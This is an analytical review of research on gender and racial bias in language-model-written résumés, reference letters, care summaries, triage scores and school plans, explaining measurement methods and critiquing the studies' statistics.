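The remaining method is to remove names, pronouns and other explicit signals of a person's demographic group, then train a classifier to guess the group from what is left. If the classifier does better than chance on documents outside its training data, the text has demographic leakage, meaning that it still contains patterns that predict the group. Because this method doesn't look for any particular quality, it can reveal unexpected differences, but it cannot show whether they matter.

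Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested German résumés in this way. They drew 30 real profiles at random from the 3,542 complete ones at a job-matching company. Each profile contained answers to a questionnaire about skills, education and preferences, with no name, gender, employer or dates. They combined every profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. All the applicants were 40 years old, and each man shared a surname with a woman, as with Marcel and Ramona Popp. Each model therefore wrote 1,200 résumés, 40 per profile, and only the name in the input differed between those 40.

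The researchers then tried to remove every explicit sign of gender. They deleted the personal details section and any names elsewhere. German job titles usually have a male and a female form, so they changed *Beraterin* (female consultant) to *Berater* and merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) into one form. They also reduced words to their basic forms and dropped any that appeared in fewer than ten résumés.

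Next they gave each word in each résumé a weight:

weight = uses in the résumé × (ln(all résumés / résumés with the word) + 1)

A word that appears in all 1,200 résumés has its count multiplied by 1, and one that appears in 120 has it multiplied by 3.3, so rarer words count for more. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each weighted count by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the name was male. A penalty on the coefficients sets most of them to zero, so the classifier relies on only a few words, between 5 and 11 on average for the three main models.

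They trained the classifier on the résumés from 80% of the profiles, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 30 times with different splits. Splitting by profile matters because résumés from the same profile are so similar. If a profile's résumés appeared in both the training and test sets, the classifier could score well by learning quirks of that profile rather than general differences between men and women. However, the same 40 names appeared in both sets, so the test doesn't directly show that the pattern extends to other names.

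The table gives the accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses, and the AUC. The AUC for gender is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man's résumé a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. For both measures, 0.50 is chance.

| Model | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | German or Turkish name: accuracy | German or Turkish name: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
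| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.521 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.636 | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.566 | 0.579 |

The Qwen figures come from a setting that limits each word choice to the 20 most likely candidates. With 64 candidates, the gender figures were slightly lower. All five models are small, so leading models may behave differently.

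The word *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a specialist, indicated a woman, and the classifier selected it in all 30 runs for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen 8B. The word that indicated a man was *Profi* ("pro") for Gemini and the merged form of *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, which also means specialist, for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini apparently called men *Fachmann* but called women *Fachkraft* rather than *Fachfrau*. Leininger and colleagues stress that these words were neutral by the time the classifier read them, but part of the leakage seems to come from ordinary German grammar that their clean-up missed. Merging all three words into one would probably lower the classifier's accuracy.

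For Qwen 8B, the words that marked a résumé as a man's also included "sport" and *ergebnisorientiert* (results-oriented), which do fit a stereotype. But when the researchers counted words from German agentic and communal lists in all the résumés, they found no consistent difference between men and women across the models. So a program could often tell a man's résumé from a woman's even though the models had not generally described men as leaders and women as helpers.

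The classifiers could hardly distinguish résumés with Turkish names from those with German names. The words they picked make sense, such as *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), which mostly came from entries listing Turkish as a native language. Accuracy near 50% does not rule out such details, because it averages over all the résumés. If 5% of the Turkish-named résumés contained a phrase that never appeared in the German-named ones, the phrase would identify those applicants, but a classifier that relied on it would reach only 52.5% accuracy.

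Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to find the words that distinguish two groups, because a senator's party influences the choice of words, not the other way round, and the researcher already knows the party. The objection is weaker when the aim is to measure leakage, which means whether a reader who doesn't know the group could work it out from the text. But it is still a good reason not to treat the selected words as a full description of how the texts differ. When several words carry the same information, a classifier with this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others.

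### Changed wording and invented details

A model can treat two people differently by describing the same facts in different words or by making up different facts. Suppose a manager's notes say that an employee ran the night shift. One letter might say that he commanded the shift and another that she looked after it, and both would be more or less true. If the first letter adds that he cut costs by a fifth, which isn't in the notes, he gets credit for something that may not have happened. Word counts and leakage classifiers can pick up both kinds of difference, but they don't distinguish between them.

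To tell whether a model was amplifying bias or passing it on, Wan and colleagues gave it a short biography and used a second program to check whether the biography supported each sentence of the letter. They treated unsupported sentences as invented and compared their tone with that of the whole letter. If the invented sentences about men were more agentic than the full letters, or those about women less so, the model was amplifying the bias. If there was no significant difference, they said it was passing the bias on. That second label makes sense only when the full letters are biased, since invented sentences in an unbiased set of letters would get it too. The check may also count ordinary praise, such as "a pleasure to work with", as invention because biographies don't include it.

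In the German study, the models had to invent many details, because the questionnaire included no employers, dates or hobbies and the prompt required them to fill in missing information realistically. Every résumé needed a section on interests, so "sport" is probably an invented detail, and it could slightly mislead an employer about the applicant. The choice between *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* is a matter of wording and could not mislead an employer in this way.

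### When a difference matters

A detectable difference in wording may not be a stereotype, or may be a harmless one. *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* both mean specialist, and a recruiter has no obvious reason to prefer either. An automated screener might react to the difference, and Leininger and colleagues describe leakage as a precondition for bias later in the process, not as evidence of it. Some differences are also too small for a reader to notice. Mao and colleagues reported three differences in the orthopaedic letters, and one of them, in the use of words about communication, was less than one word per letter.

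To show harm, a researcher needs evidence of how readers respond. One option is to have people rate the letters without knowing whether each is about a man or a woman. Madera and colleagues had six psychology professors do this. Leakage is also a problem here, because raters who can guess the gender may bring in their own views of men and women.

Stronger evidence that trait words matter comes from an experiment in which they changed hiring decisions. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people evaluated two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, with a writing assistant that suggested phrases. The suggestions for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically female ("supportive") or stereotypically male ("analytical"), depending on the participant's group. Participants who got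 the male suggestions rated Jennifer as more competent, were more likely to choose her as the leader and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. An ordinary letter probably has a smaller effect on its reader, because these participants were writing the evaluations themselves and the suggestions differed much more sharply than most model-written letters do.

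## Do models write letters, résumés and appraisals differently by gender and race?

Language models from 2023 and 2024 described men in more agentic terms than women when the prompt gave little more than a name and an occupation. In the largest comparison, the difference was about one sentence in twenty. The difference seems to be smaller when the prompt includes facts about the person, and the evidence on newer models is too patchy to show whether it persists. Far fewer studies have looked at race, and most of the numbers on it come from a single study.

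### ChatGPT and Alpaca in 2023

In the first of two experiments, Wan and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a name, gender, age and occupation, and it wrote 120 letters. They counted words in nine categories and calculated the odds ratio of men's letters to women's for each. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words and 0.91 for communal words. It was between 1.06 and 1.08 for ability, leadership and outstanding quality, and professional words showed no difference. They treated this experiment as preliminary and did not test the ratios for significance. With only 120 letters, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

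The second experiment is closer to how people use these tools. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia, swapped names and gendered words so that each career belonged to a man in one version and a woman in the other, and asked for a letter based on each version. They obtained 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, a small model that Stanford University released in 2023.

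With both models, letters about men had a larger share of agentic sentences. The paper reports test statistics rather than the shares, but if half the letters were about men, the gap was about 0.27 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca. With a gap of 0.27, a randomly chosen letter about a man would be more agentic than a randomly chosen letter about a woman about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. ChatGPT's letters about men were also more positive, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and Alpaca's were slightly more formal, by 0.09. Wan and colleagues also counted differences in ChatGPT's formality and Alpaca's positivity as significant, but they used a 10% threshold, and neither is significant at the usual 5%.

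The most distinctive words fit the stereotype less closely. ChatGPT's adjectives for women included "warm" and "emotional", but those for men included "humble", "generous" and "kind", and its nouns for women included "trailblazer", "force" and "icon". Rare words tend to dominate such lists, so the lists are weak evidence either way. Some entries, such as "actor" and "actress", differ only because the words themselves are gendered.

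### Did the invented sentences make it worse?

Wan and colleagues also tested for "hallucination bias", their term for bias in the sentences a model invents. They checked whether these sentences were more formal, positive or agentic than the full letters when the letters were for men, and less so when they were for women.

The sentences ChatGPT invented about men were significantly more formal and positive than the full letters, and the sentences it invented about women were significantly less agentic. Wan and colleagues concluded that the model was amplifying gender bias.

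Their other p-values suggest instead that invention shifted the tone in the same direction for both genders. The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for a difference in only one direction, so a p-value close to 1 means that the difference clearly ran the other way. The p-values for women's formality and positivity were 1.00, so the invented sentences about women, like those about men, were more formal and more positive than the full letters. The p-value for men's agency was also 1.00, so the invented sentences about men, like those about women, were less agentic. The same holds for Alpaca on all three measures.

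A mundane explanation is that the sentences a biography doesn't support are often general praise, such as a remark that someone is a joy to work with, which is positive and not very agentic whoever it describes. The invented sentences could still have shifted the tone further for one gender than for the other, but showing that would require comparing invented sentences about men with those about women, which these tests did not do.

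### The same names under six prompts

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to see what ordinary users would get, so research assistants typed each request into ChatGPT by hand and opened a new session for every letter. They did this in May and June 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers preregistered their predictions. They used six prompts with 100 historically male and 100 historically female American names, which produced 1,200 of their 1,400 letters.

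Three of the prompts were short requests for a letter for a research position, an early career award or a "kind colleague" award. The other three were longer versions of the same requests. None of the six included anything about what the person had done, so ChatGPT had to make up the whole career.

The table shows whose letters contained significantly more words of each kind after correction for multiple tests. Clout is LIWC's score for confidence and status.

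| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words | References to people | Clout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research position | No difference | No difference | Women | Women |
| Research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference | Women | Women |
| Early career award | Men | No difference | Women | Women |
| Biological scientist award (longer) | Women | Women | Women | Women |
| Kind colleague award | Men | Women | Women | Women |
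| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award (longer) | Women | Women | Men | No difference |

The results supported the stereotype of women as communal more consistently than the stereotype of men as agentic. Communal words were more common in women's letters under three prompts and were not more common in men's letters under any prompt. Agentic words were more common in men's letters under two prompts and in women's under two others, and the gender difference in achievement words also changed direction between prompts. Under the last prompt, 24 of the 28 categories differed by gender, but only 10 of them in the direction that Kaplan and colleagues had predicted.

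Reviews of human-written letters have found more expressions of doubt, such as faint praise, in letters about women than in letters about men. ChatGPT's letters showed little sign of this. Its letters about women had fewer negations than those about men under three prompts, and fewer tentative words under two others. The researchers dropped their measure of emotional tone because almost every letter was so positive that there was no variation to analyse.

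The remaining 200 letters were for the early career award, 100 for James and 100 for Mary. Mary's letters contained more communal words than James's but also more agentic ones, even though letters for women's names as a group contained fewer agentic words under the same prompt. A test that uses only one name per gender can therefore give the wrong impression of how a model treats men and women, even with 100 letters per name.

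### Letters, biographies and reviews in three models

Wan and Chang built a larger test, the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE). Its 5,400 prompts ask for 2,400 biographies, 2,400 reference letters and 600 reviews of professors. Each prompt states the person's race and gender. A typical one asks for a letter for Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef, and gives no other details about her. Wan and Chang ran the prompts through a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and used their classifier to estimate the share of agentic sentences in the output.

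All three models wrote more agentically about men than about women in all three kinds of text, with gaps between 3.3 and 5.8 percentage points. For reference letters, the gap was 4.7 points with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and 5.4 with Mistral. On average, a twenty-sentence letter about a man would have about one more agentic sentence than a letter of the same length about a woman.

The professor reviews are the closest of these texts to a job appraisal, though only a rough stand-in, since students write them rather than managers. The gaps in those reviews were 3.3 points for GPT-3.5, 4.1 for Mistral and 5.8 for Llama 3. Neither LABE nor the 2025 and 2026 studies below include cover letters.

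Wan and Chang conclude that models show more gender bias than human writers. Their figures support this for professor reviews, where the gap in real reviews from the website RateMyProfessors was only 0.9 points, but mostly not for biographies. Human-written biographies had a gap of 5.1 points, larger than the gap for GPT-3.5 (4.2) or Llama 3 (4.3) and just below the one for Mistral (5.4). Wan and Chang could not find a public collection of human-written letters, so they used the biography-based letters from the 2023 study as a substitute. Those letters were also written by models, so the comparison can't show whether models are more biased than people when writing letters.

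### Newer models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) repeated the bare request for a letter with 16 newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. In each of five runs, every model wrote 24 letters for Kelly and 24 for Joseph, with varying ages and occupations. A model's answers to a questionnaire about sexism did not predict how it wrote. If anything, models with less sexist answers wrote more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism on the questionnaire but used many communal words for women.

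The word lists behind these scores exaggerate the stereotype. The communal list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" is both the object form and the possessive, as in "we admire her" and "her work", possessives count as communal words in a woman's letter but not in a man's. Jung and colleagues quote a sentence from Gemini that begins "Her warm and generous spirit makes her a beloved member". If capitals are ignored, three of those words are on the list, and two of them are "her". The same sentence about a man would score two. The final score averages five categories, which dilutes the error, but letters contain so many possessives that the scores are poor evidence of how stereotyped the newer models are.

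Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, tested GPT-5 through the ChatGPT website in August and September 2025. They invented profiles of 24 Italian graduates under 35, half of them women, and submitted each profile three times. Each profile stated the person's gender, age, broad field of experience and seniority (junior or senior). GPT-5 had to suggest a job and an industry and give three adjectives describing the person.

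The adjectives differed by gender. Of the 108 for women, 25% were relational or emotional, such as "empathetic", compared with 10% of the 108 for men. A larger share of the men's adjectives described leadership and influence (23% vs. 12%) and practicality and reliability (34% vs. 19%). The p-value was 0.002, but this probably overstates the certainty because the test treats the adjectives as independent, although three came from each answer and nine from each profile. One researcher sorted the adjectives into groups and the others then checked the groupings. The paper does not mention hiding the candidates' gender during this step.

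The suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly between men and women. GPT-5 suggested jobs in human resources for five women and one man, and jobs in operations or manufacturing for six men and three women, but differences of this size often arise by chance in 72 answers. The study detected a difference in wording, but it was too small to rule out a real tendency to steer men and women towards different jobs.

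### Do concrete facts shrink the difference?

Most of the studies above used prompts with almost no facts about the person, whereas a manager who asks for a reference letter usually supplies some. If the difference comes mainly from details the model has to fill in, it should shrink when the prompt provides more of them.

Wan and Chang scored their substitute for human letters, the biography-based letters, with the same classifier as the letters from bare prompts, so the two sets can be compared. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) later used this classifier on career plans, which are short essays about what job would suit a person and why. The table gives the share of agentic sentences in each case, with differences calculated before rounding.

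| Text | Facts in the prompt | About men | About women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters by GPT-3.5 | None | 57.9% | 53.3% | 4.7 points |
| Letters by Mistral 7B | None | 53.1% | 47.7% | 5.4 points |
| Letters by Llama 3 8B | None | 60.2% | 55.5% | 4.7 points |
| Letters from the 2023 study | Wikipedia biography | 57.5% | 55.2% | 2.3 points |
| Career plans by Llama 3.3 70B | Short biography | 61.0% | 59.1% | 1.9 points |

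Demographic differences are about half as large in letters written with a biography as in those written without one. This is consistent with facts reducing the differences, but the two sets of letters also differ in other ways. The prompts without a biography stated the person's race, the biographies came from Wikipedia, and the occupations and model versions were different. None of these experiments varied only the number of facts.

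Hossain and colleagues controlled the facts more carefully. They wrote four biographies of recent graduates, each with two agentic experiences, such as being president of the debate club, and two communal ones, such as tutoring first-year students in statistics. Llama 3.3 used these biographies to write 400 career plans about men and 400 about women. The gap of 1.9 points in favour of men was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 points in favour of women to 4.2 in favour of men. The model recommended a male-dominated occupation in 67.5% of the plans for each gender.

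The measure could have detected a large bias, since the gap rose to 34 points when Hossain and colleagues instructed the model to follow gender stereotypes. But the prompt that produced the smaller gap also told the model not to be biased and to suggest careers only on the basis of the person's experience, skills and interests. The result therefore can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of that instruction.

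Hossain and colleagues also asked students to write career plans from the same biographies without AI. Their plans favoured men by 11.7 points, a much larger gap than the model's. The students wrote only 20 plans for each gender, so the true gap could be as small as 1 point or as large as 23.

Two studies described earlier also gave the model plenty of facts and had similar results. Leininger and colleagues' German résumés showed no consistent difference in agentic or communal language, and changing the name barely affected Nghiem and colleagues' résumé summaries.

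Extra context seems to help when it supplies material that the model would otherwise invent, but a longer prompt alone does not help. Kaplan and colleagues' longer prompts, which added the title of an award or the location of a job, reversed some differences without removing them. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), adding a theme and a region widened the gender differences in climate messages from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a large Mistral model. Those messages addressed groups of people, however, and the added context contained no facts about anyone's work.

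The studies of GPT-5 profiles, career plans and letters from 16 models all used models released before 2026. We don't yet know how the newest models write about a man and a woman with the same record when given no instruction about bias.

### Evidence on race

There is much less evidence on race than on gender. The studies by Wan, Kaplan, Jung, Ullasci, Hossain and their respective colleagues compared only men's and women's documents. Wan and Chang's benchmark is the main source of figures on race, and all its figures come from models that are now old.

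In LABE, texts about white people were more agentic than texts about Black people for every model and every kind of text. For letters, the gap was 3.0 points with GPT-3.5, 3.1 with Mistral and 6.0 with Llama 3. The largest gap, 9.9 points, was in Llama 3's professor reviews. But texts about Asian people were the most agentic of all in three of the nine combinations of model and kind of text, including GPT-3.5's biographies and professor reviews.

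The next table divides the letters by both race and gender and gives the percentage of agentic sentences.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Hispanic women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.9 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.4 | 46.3 | 54.0 | 48.5 |
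| Llama 3 8B | 62.9 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 60.5 | 53.8 | 60.8 | 57.0 |

Wan and Chang emphasise intersectional bias, or bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Letters about Black women were 7 to 10 points less agentic than letters about white men. Across all three kinds of text, those about Black women were the least agentic in five of the nine combinations, and those about Hispanic women were the least agentic in the other four.

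Black women faced no penalty in the letters beyond the separate ones for race and gender. With GPT-3.5, white women were 4.8 points below white men and Black men were 3.1 points below white men, which adds up to 7.9. Black women were 7.5 points below white men. Their gap was also smaller than the sum with Mistral and Llama 3. For Hispanic women, the gap was about 2 points larger than the sum with Mistral and Llama 3, but not with GPT-3.5. Wan and Chang averaged their results over three runs and did not report margins of error, so differences of 2 points may be noise.

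The prompts also limit how far these figures apply to real letters. A manager asking a model for a reference would rarely state that the employee is Black or Hispanic. When a prompt does state this, the model might treat the person's background as something to write about and add, for instance, a sentence about mentoring or community work, which the classifier would probably label communal. The gap could be smaller if a name were the only cue.

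A newer study, *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, did vary names. Presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, it compared ChatGPT letters for fictional students using prompts with different names and qualities, such as "analytical" or "kind". The researchers also asked faculty members to guess each applicant's race and gender from the letter. According to the abstract, details as small as a last name changed the content. The abstract doesn't report how large the differences were or which version of ChatGPT was used, so it can't show whether the racial gap has grown or shrunk since LABE.

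These studies also don't show whether concrete facts reduce a racial gap, because LABE's prompts contained none. The closest test is the German résumé study, in which the models worked from detailed profiles and classifiers detected little effect of a Turkish name.

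## Do models describe patients, clients, suspects and pupils differently?

When two models from 2024 summarised identical social care records, one wrote less about women's health than about men's, and the other treated both alike. In medicine, schools and policing, researchers have mostly tested the scores and multiple-choice answers that models give about people, not the records models write. The results of those tests range from no detectable difference to large differences.

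People seldom see the records written about them, so a slanted description can go uncorrected for years while officials use it to decide who gets care, extra teaching or a visit from the police. When a model summarises a record, the source supplies the facts, so the model has little need to invent anything, unlike when it writes a reference letter from a name alone. But it has to leave out most of the material, and its choice of what to omit can introduce bias.

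### Social care

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, taken from real records at a London local authority. Llama 3 tidied the spelling of each record and then wrote a second version with the gender changed, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. Rickman dropped records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the gender would have changed the situation, and kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs.

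Four small models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B came out in 2024, and BART and T5 in 2019. Rickman then counted how often the summaries used words from lists on several themes. The table gives the totals for the 2024 models.

| Words about | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
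| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three of Gemma's differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of Llama 3's were. The average gap is small, at about one extra physical-health word in every five or six summaries of men. The test overstates the certainty because it treats every word as independent, although each record produced six summaries. However, Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 synthetic records.

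Some individual summaries differed much more. In one pair, the man's summary described a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. The summaries more often described women as managing well "despite" their impairments.

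Programs that score the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative than its summaries of women. A negative tone would count against a man in a reference letter, but councils give care to people with greater needs, so a bleaker summary could help him. The study measured only the text, so it can't show whether social workers would offer women less care.

If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model may have left it out of the woman's or invented it for the man. Rickman checked this by searching the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. The four models had about 1.6 million opportunities to add a term that was not in the record, and they did so 18 times, 11 of them for women. The differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women therefore came mainly from leaving information out.

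The study does not establish why Gemma's summaries differed by gender and Llama 3's did not. One partial explanation may be that Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes…") and a man's by describing the man. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in summaries of women and 2,726 times in summaries of men. Describing the document leaves less room for a diagnosis, especially in the shortest summaries, which were limited to 50 tokens. It is still unclear why a woman's name would prompt this kind of opening.

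The two models had different training text and different post-training, and either could explain their different results. Llama 3 also prepared both versions of every record and may handle its own wording more consistently, though the study did not test this. The same 8B model did show gender bias in Wan and Chang's benchmark, where it had no facts to work from and used less agentic language in letters about women.

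### How to test for omission

Omissions are hard to notice because every sentence in a summary can still be true. A social worker who reads that Mrs Smith had "health complications" has no reason to suspect that a summary about a man would have named the conditions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) calls this kind of selective attention "inclusion bias" and distinguishes it from "hallucination bias", which distorts what people said.

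The most direct test is to check whether the same source facts survive in both versions. Before generating any summaries, a researcher lists the facts in each record that a reader would need, such as diagnoses, recent falls and tasks that the person can't manage. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study then marks each fact as present or missing in each summary. The calculation then works like that for a callback gap. If b is the number of facts that survive only in the man's summary, c the number that survive only in the woman's, and n the number of all facts, then

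omission gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

If 600 records contain ten important facts each, and 420 facts appear only in summaries of the man's version and 300 only in summaries of the woman's, the gap is (420 − 300) / 6,000, or 2 percentage points. The researcher also needs to summarise each version more than once to measure how much the summaries vary by chance, and should calculate the margin of error using the record, not the fact, as the unit.

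The hardest part is deciding whether a detail has survived. If "delirium and a chest infection" becomes "health complications", a trace of the detail remains, but it would not help anyone plan the person's care. A scale with three levels (specific, vague and missing) would record this loss, while a plain yes or no might not. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) uses similar measures, scoring summaries of medical research on how much information about patients' ages they retain, omit or invent.

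*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tests whether differences between summaries affect decisions, which a count of the facts they keep can't show. Models summarise texts that contain a balance of positive and negative points and differ only in the person's demographic group. A program then masks any words that reveal the group, and the model makes a decision from the masked summary. If the decisions still differ by group, the selection or wording of the facts must be responsible. The weakness of this test is that a model makes the decisions instead of a social worker or doctor.

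### Medicine

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 British and American consultations. They had two AI models try to refute every suspected error and counted only the errors that survived. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one such error, often in information about allergies or medication. Some notes of telephone calls reported a physical examination, which could not have happened.

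That rate covers all patients together. No published study seems to have tested whether scribes make more errors, or different ones, for some groups of patients than for others. Testing this would require a large audit. If Fox and colleagues' notes were split evenly between two groups, they could be used to reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more.

AI scribes may record some patients' words less accurately than others'. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites 2020 research by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The technology has improved since, but a scribe still can't record a symptom that it fails to recognize in speech. Changing the name in a transcript would not reveal these errors, because they occur during transcription. According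 to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of scribes cover mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations, so they would also miss errors that arise when a patient uses an interpreter or switches between languages.

There is much more evidence on triage, deciding how urgently each patient needs to be seen. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave five models two versions of each of 9,346 cases from a Boston emergency department, changing the patient's gender and first name between the two versions. The models scored urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The share of cases in which a model gave the two versions different scores ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

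Gemini 3 Flash gave the man and the woman different urgency scores in 11.7% of pairs. The woman received the less urgent score in 6.7% of pairs and the man in 5.0%, a net gap of 1.7 percentage points against women. Nemotron's scores differed almost four times as often, but the differences split nearly evenly, with a net gap of about 1.8 percentage points against men. Some of Nemotron's differences may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain Gemini's, because its scores changed only about 0.4% of the time when the researchers repeated an identical request.

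DeepSeek-V3.1 had the clearest bias, giving the woman the less urgent score 2.15 times as often as the man. Its scores matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for women and men, so a hospital that checked only how well they matched would have missed the bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran swapped patients' race in their triage test, which *EQUITRIAGE* did not do. They found no significant differences but could not rule out small ones.

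The evidence on pain mostly shows no difference by race or sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, several in more than one configuration, on 56 cases of patients in pain. They varied the patients' race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. All differences in the models' pain ratings were less than one point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

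The results on opioids are much less certain. In a smaller experiment with four models, Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. The experiment could easily have missed a gap as large as the one in a study they cite of real emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. A white man received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an earlier study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested lower pain-medication needs for women, so the result may depend on the version or the prompt.

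The triage and pain audits may agree more than they seem to, because a net gap of 1.7 points is clear in 9,346 cases but would be very hard to detect in 56.

Both audits collected scores and treatment choices, so they don't show how the models would describe patients in writing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats whether a model's answer is stable and whether its explanation contains stereotypes as separate things to test, because a model can give two patients the same diagnosis but justify it differently.

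Older models showed some clear stereotypes. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that when researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it made the patient Black 97% of the time. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. But *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation for Healthcare-Related Tasks* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2023) found almost no difference in tone when ChatGPT wrote instructions for 100 patients with HIV, each under four racial or ethnic labels.

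Reviews of this literature can make bias look more uniform than it is. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies found gender bias. One of them is Kaplan and colleagues' study of recommendation letters, which the review describes as finding more agentic language for men. The study found this difference with only two of its six prompts.

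### Schools

Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that assesses technology for children, tested four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a moderate risk. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the researchers asked for a behaviour plan for a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with white-coded names and 50 times with Black-coded names, half male and half female. They concluded that MagicSchool and Google's Gemini recommended more punitive measures for pupils with Black-coded names.

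In Chalkbeat's examples from Gemini, the plan for Annie called for calm, consistent responses to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan called for immediate responses, and reinforcement only for "desired behaviors". Kareem's did not mention reinforcement. These are three plans out of a hundred or more, and Chalkbeat gives no counts. Even the full sample could reveal only large differences. If about half of the plans recommended positive reinforcement, the two groups would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time.

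Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the finding. Google still turned off the Google Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies, so that it could test the tool further. MagicSchool pointed out that it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names. In its guidance on *AI Teacher Assistants*, Common Sense Media advises against using AI for behaviour plans at all, because the plans require information gathered over a long time and the tools work from very little information.

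*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) counts how often an AI assistant included particular measures in education plans for imaginary pupils who differed only in race. In July 2024, Hardy used Khanmigo, an assistant from the education non-profit Khan Academy, to write individualized education programs, the legally binding plans that US schools prepare for pupils with disabilities. Each prompt described a pupil who struggled in a third-grade maths class and was good at sports. Hardy added spaces to the prompt to get different plans, and coded 69 of them by hand. The table shows how many plans included each measure.

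| Measure in the plan | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone other than the teacher | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Timers to keep the pupil on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines to reduce misbehaviour | 60% | 30% | 5% |

The assistant's plans gave White pupils more teaching and Black pupils more control of their behaviour. The differences remain statistically significant after correction for the 16 measures that Hardy tested. But he entered the pupil's race in the disability field, as in "student is Black", which a teacher is unlikely to do. The assistant may therefore have treated race as the condition that the plan had to address. The result is good evidence that the system had learned a stereotype, but little evidence of what happens when a teacher enters a real disability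 and a name.

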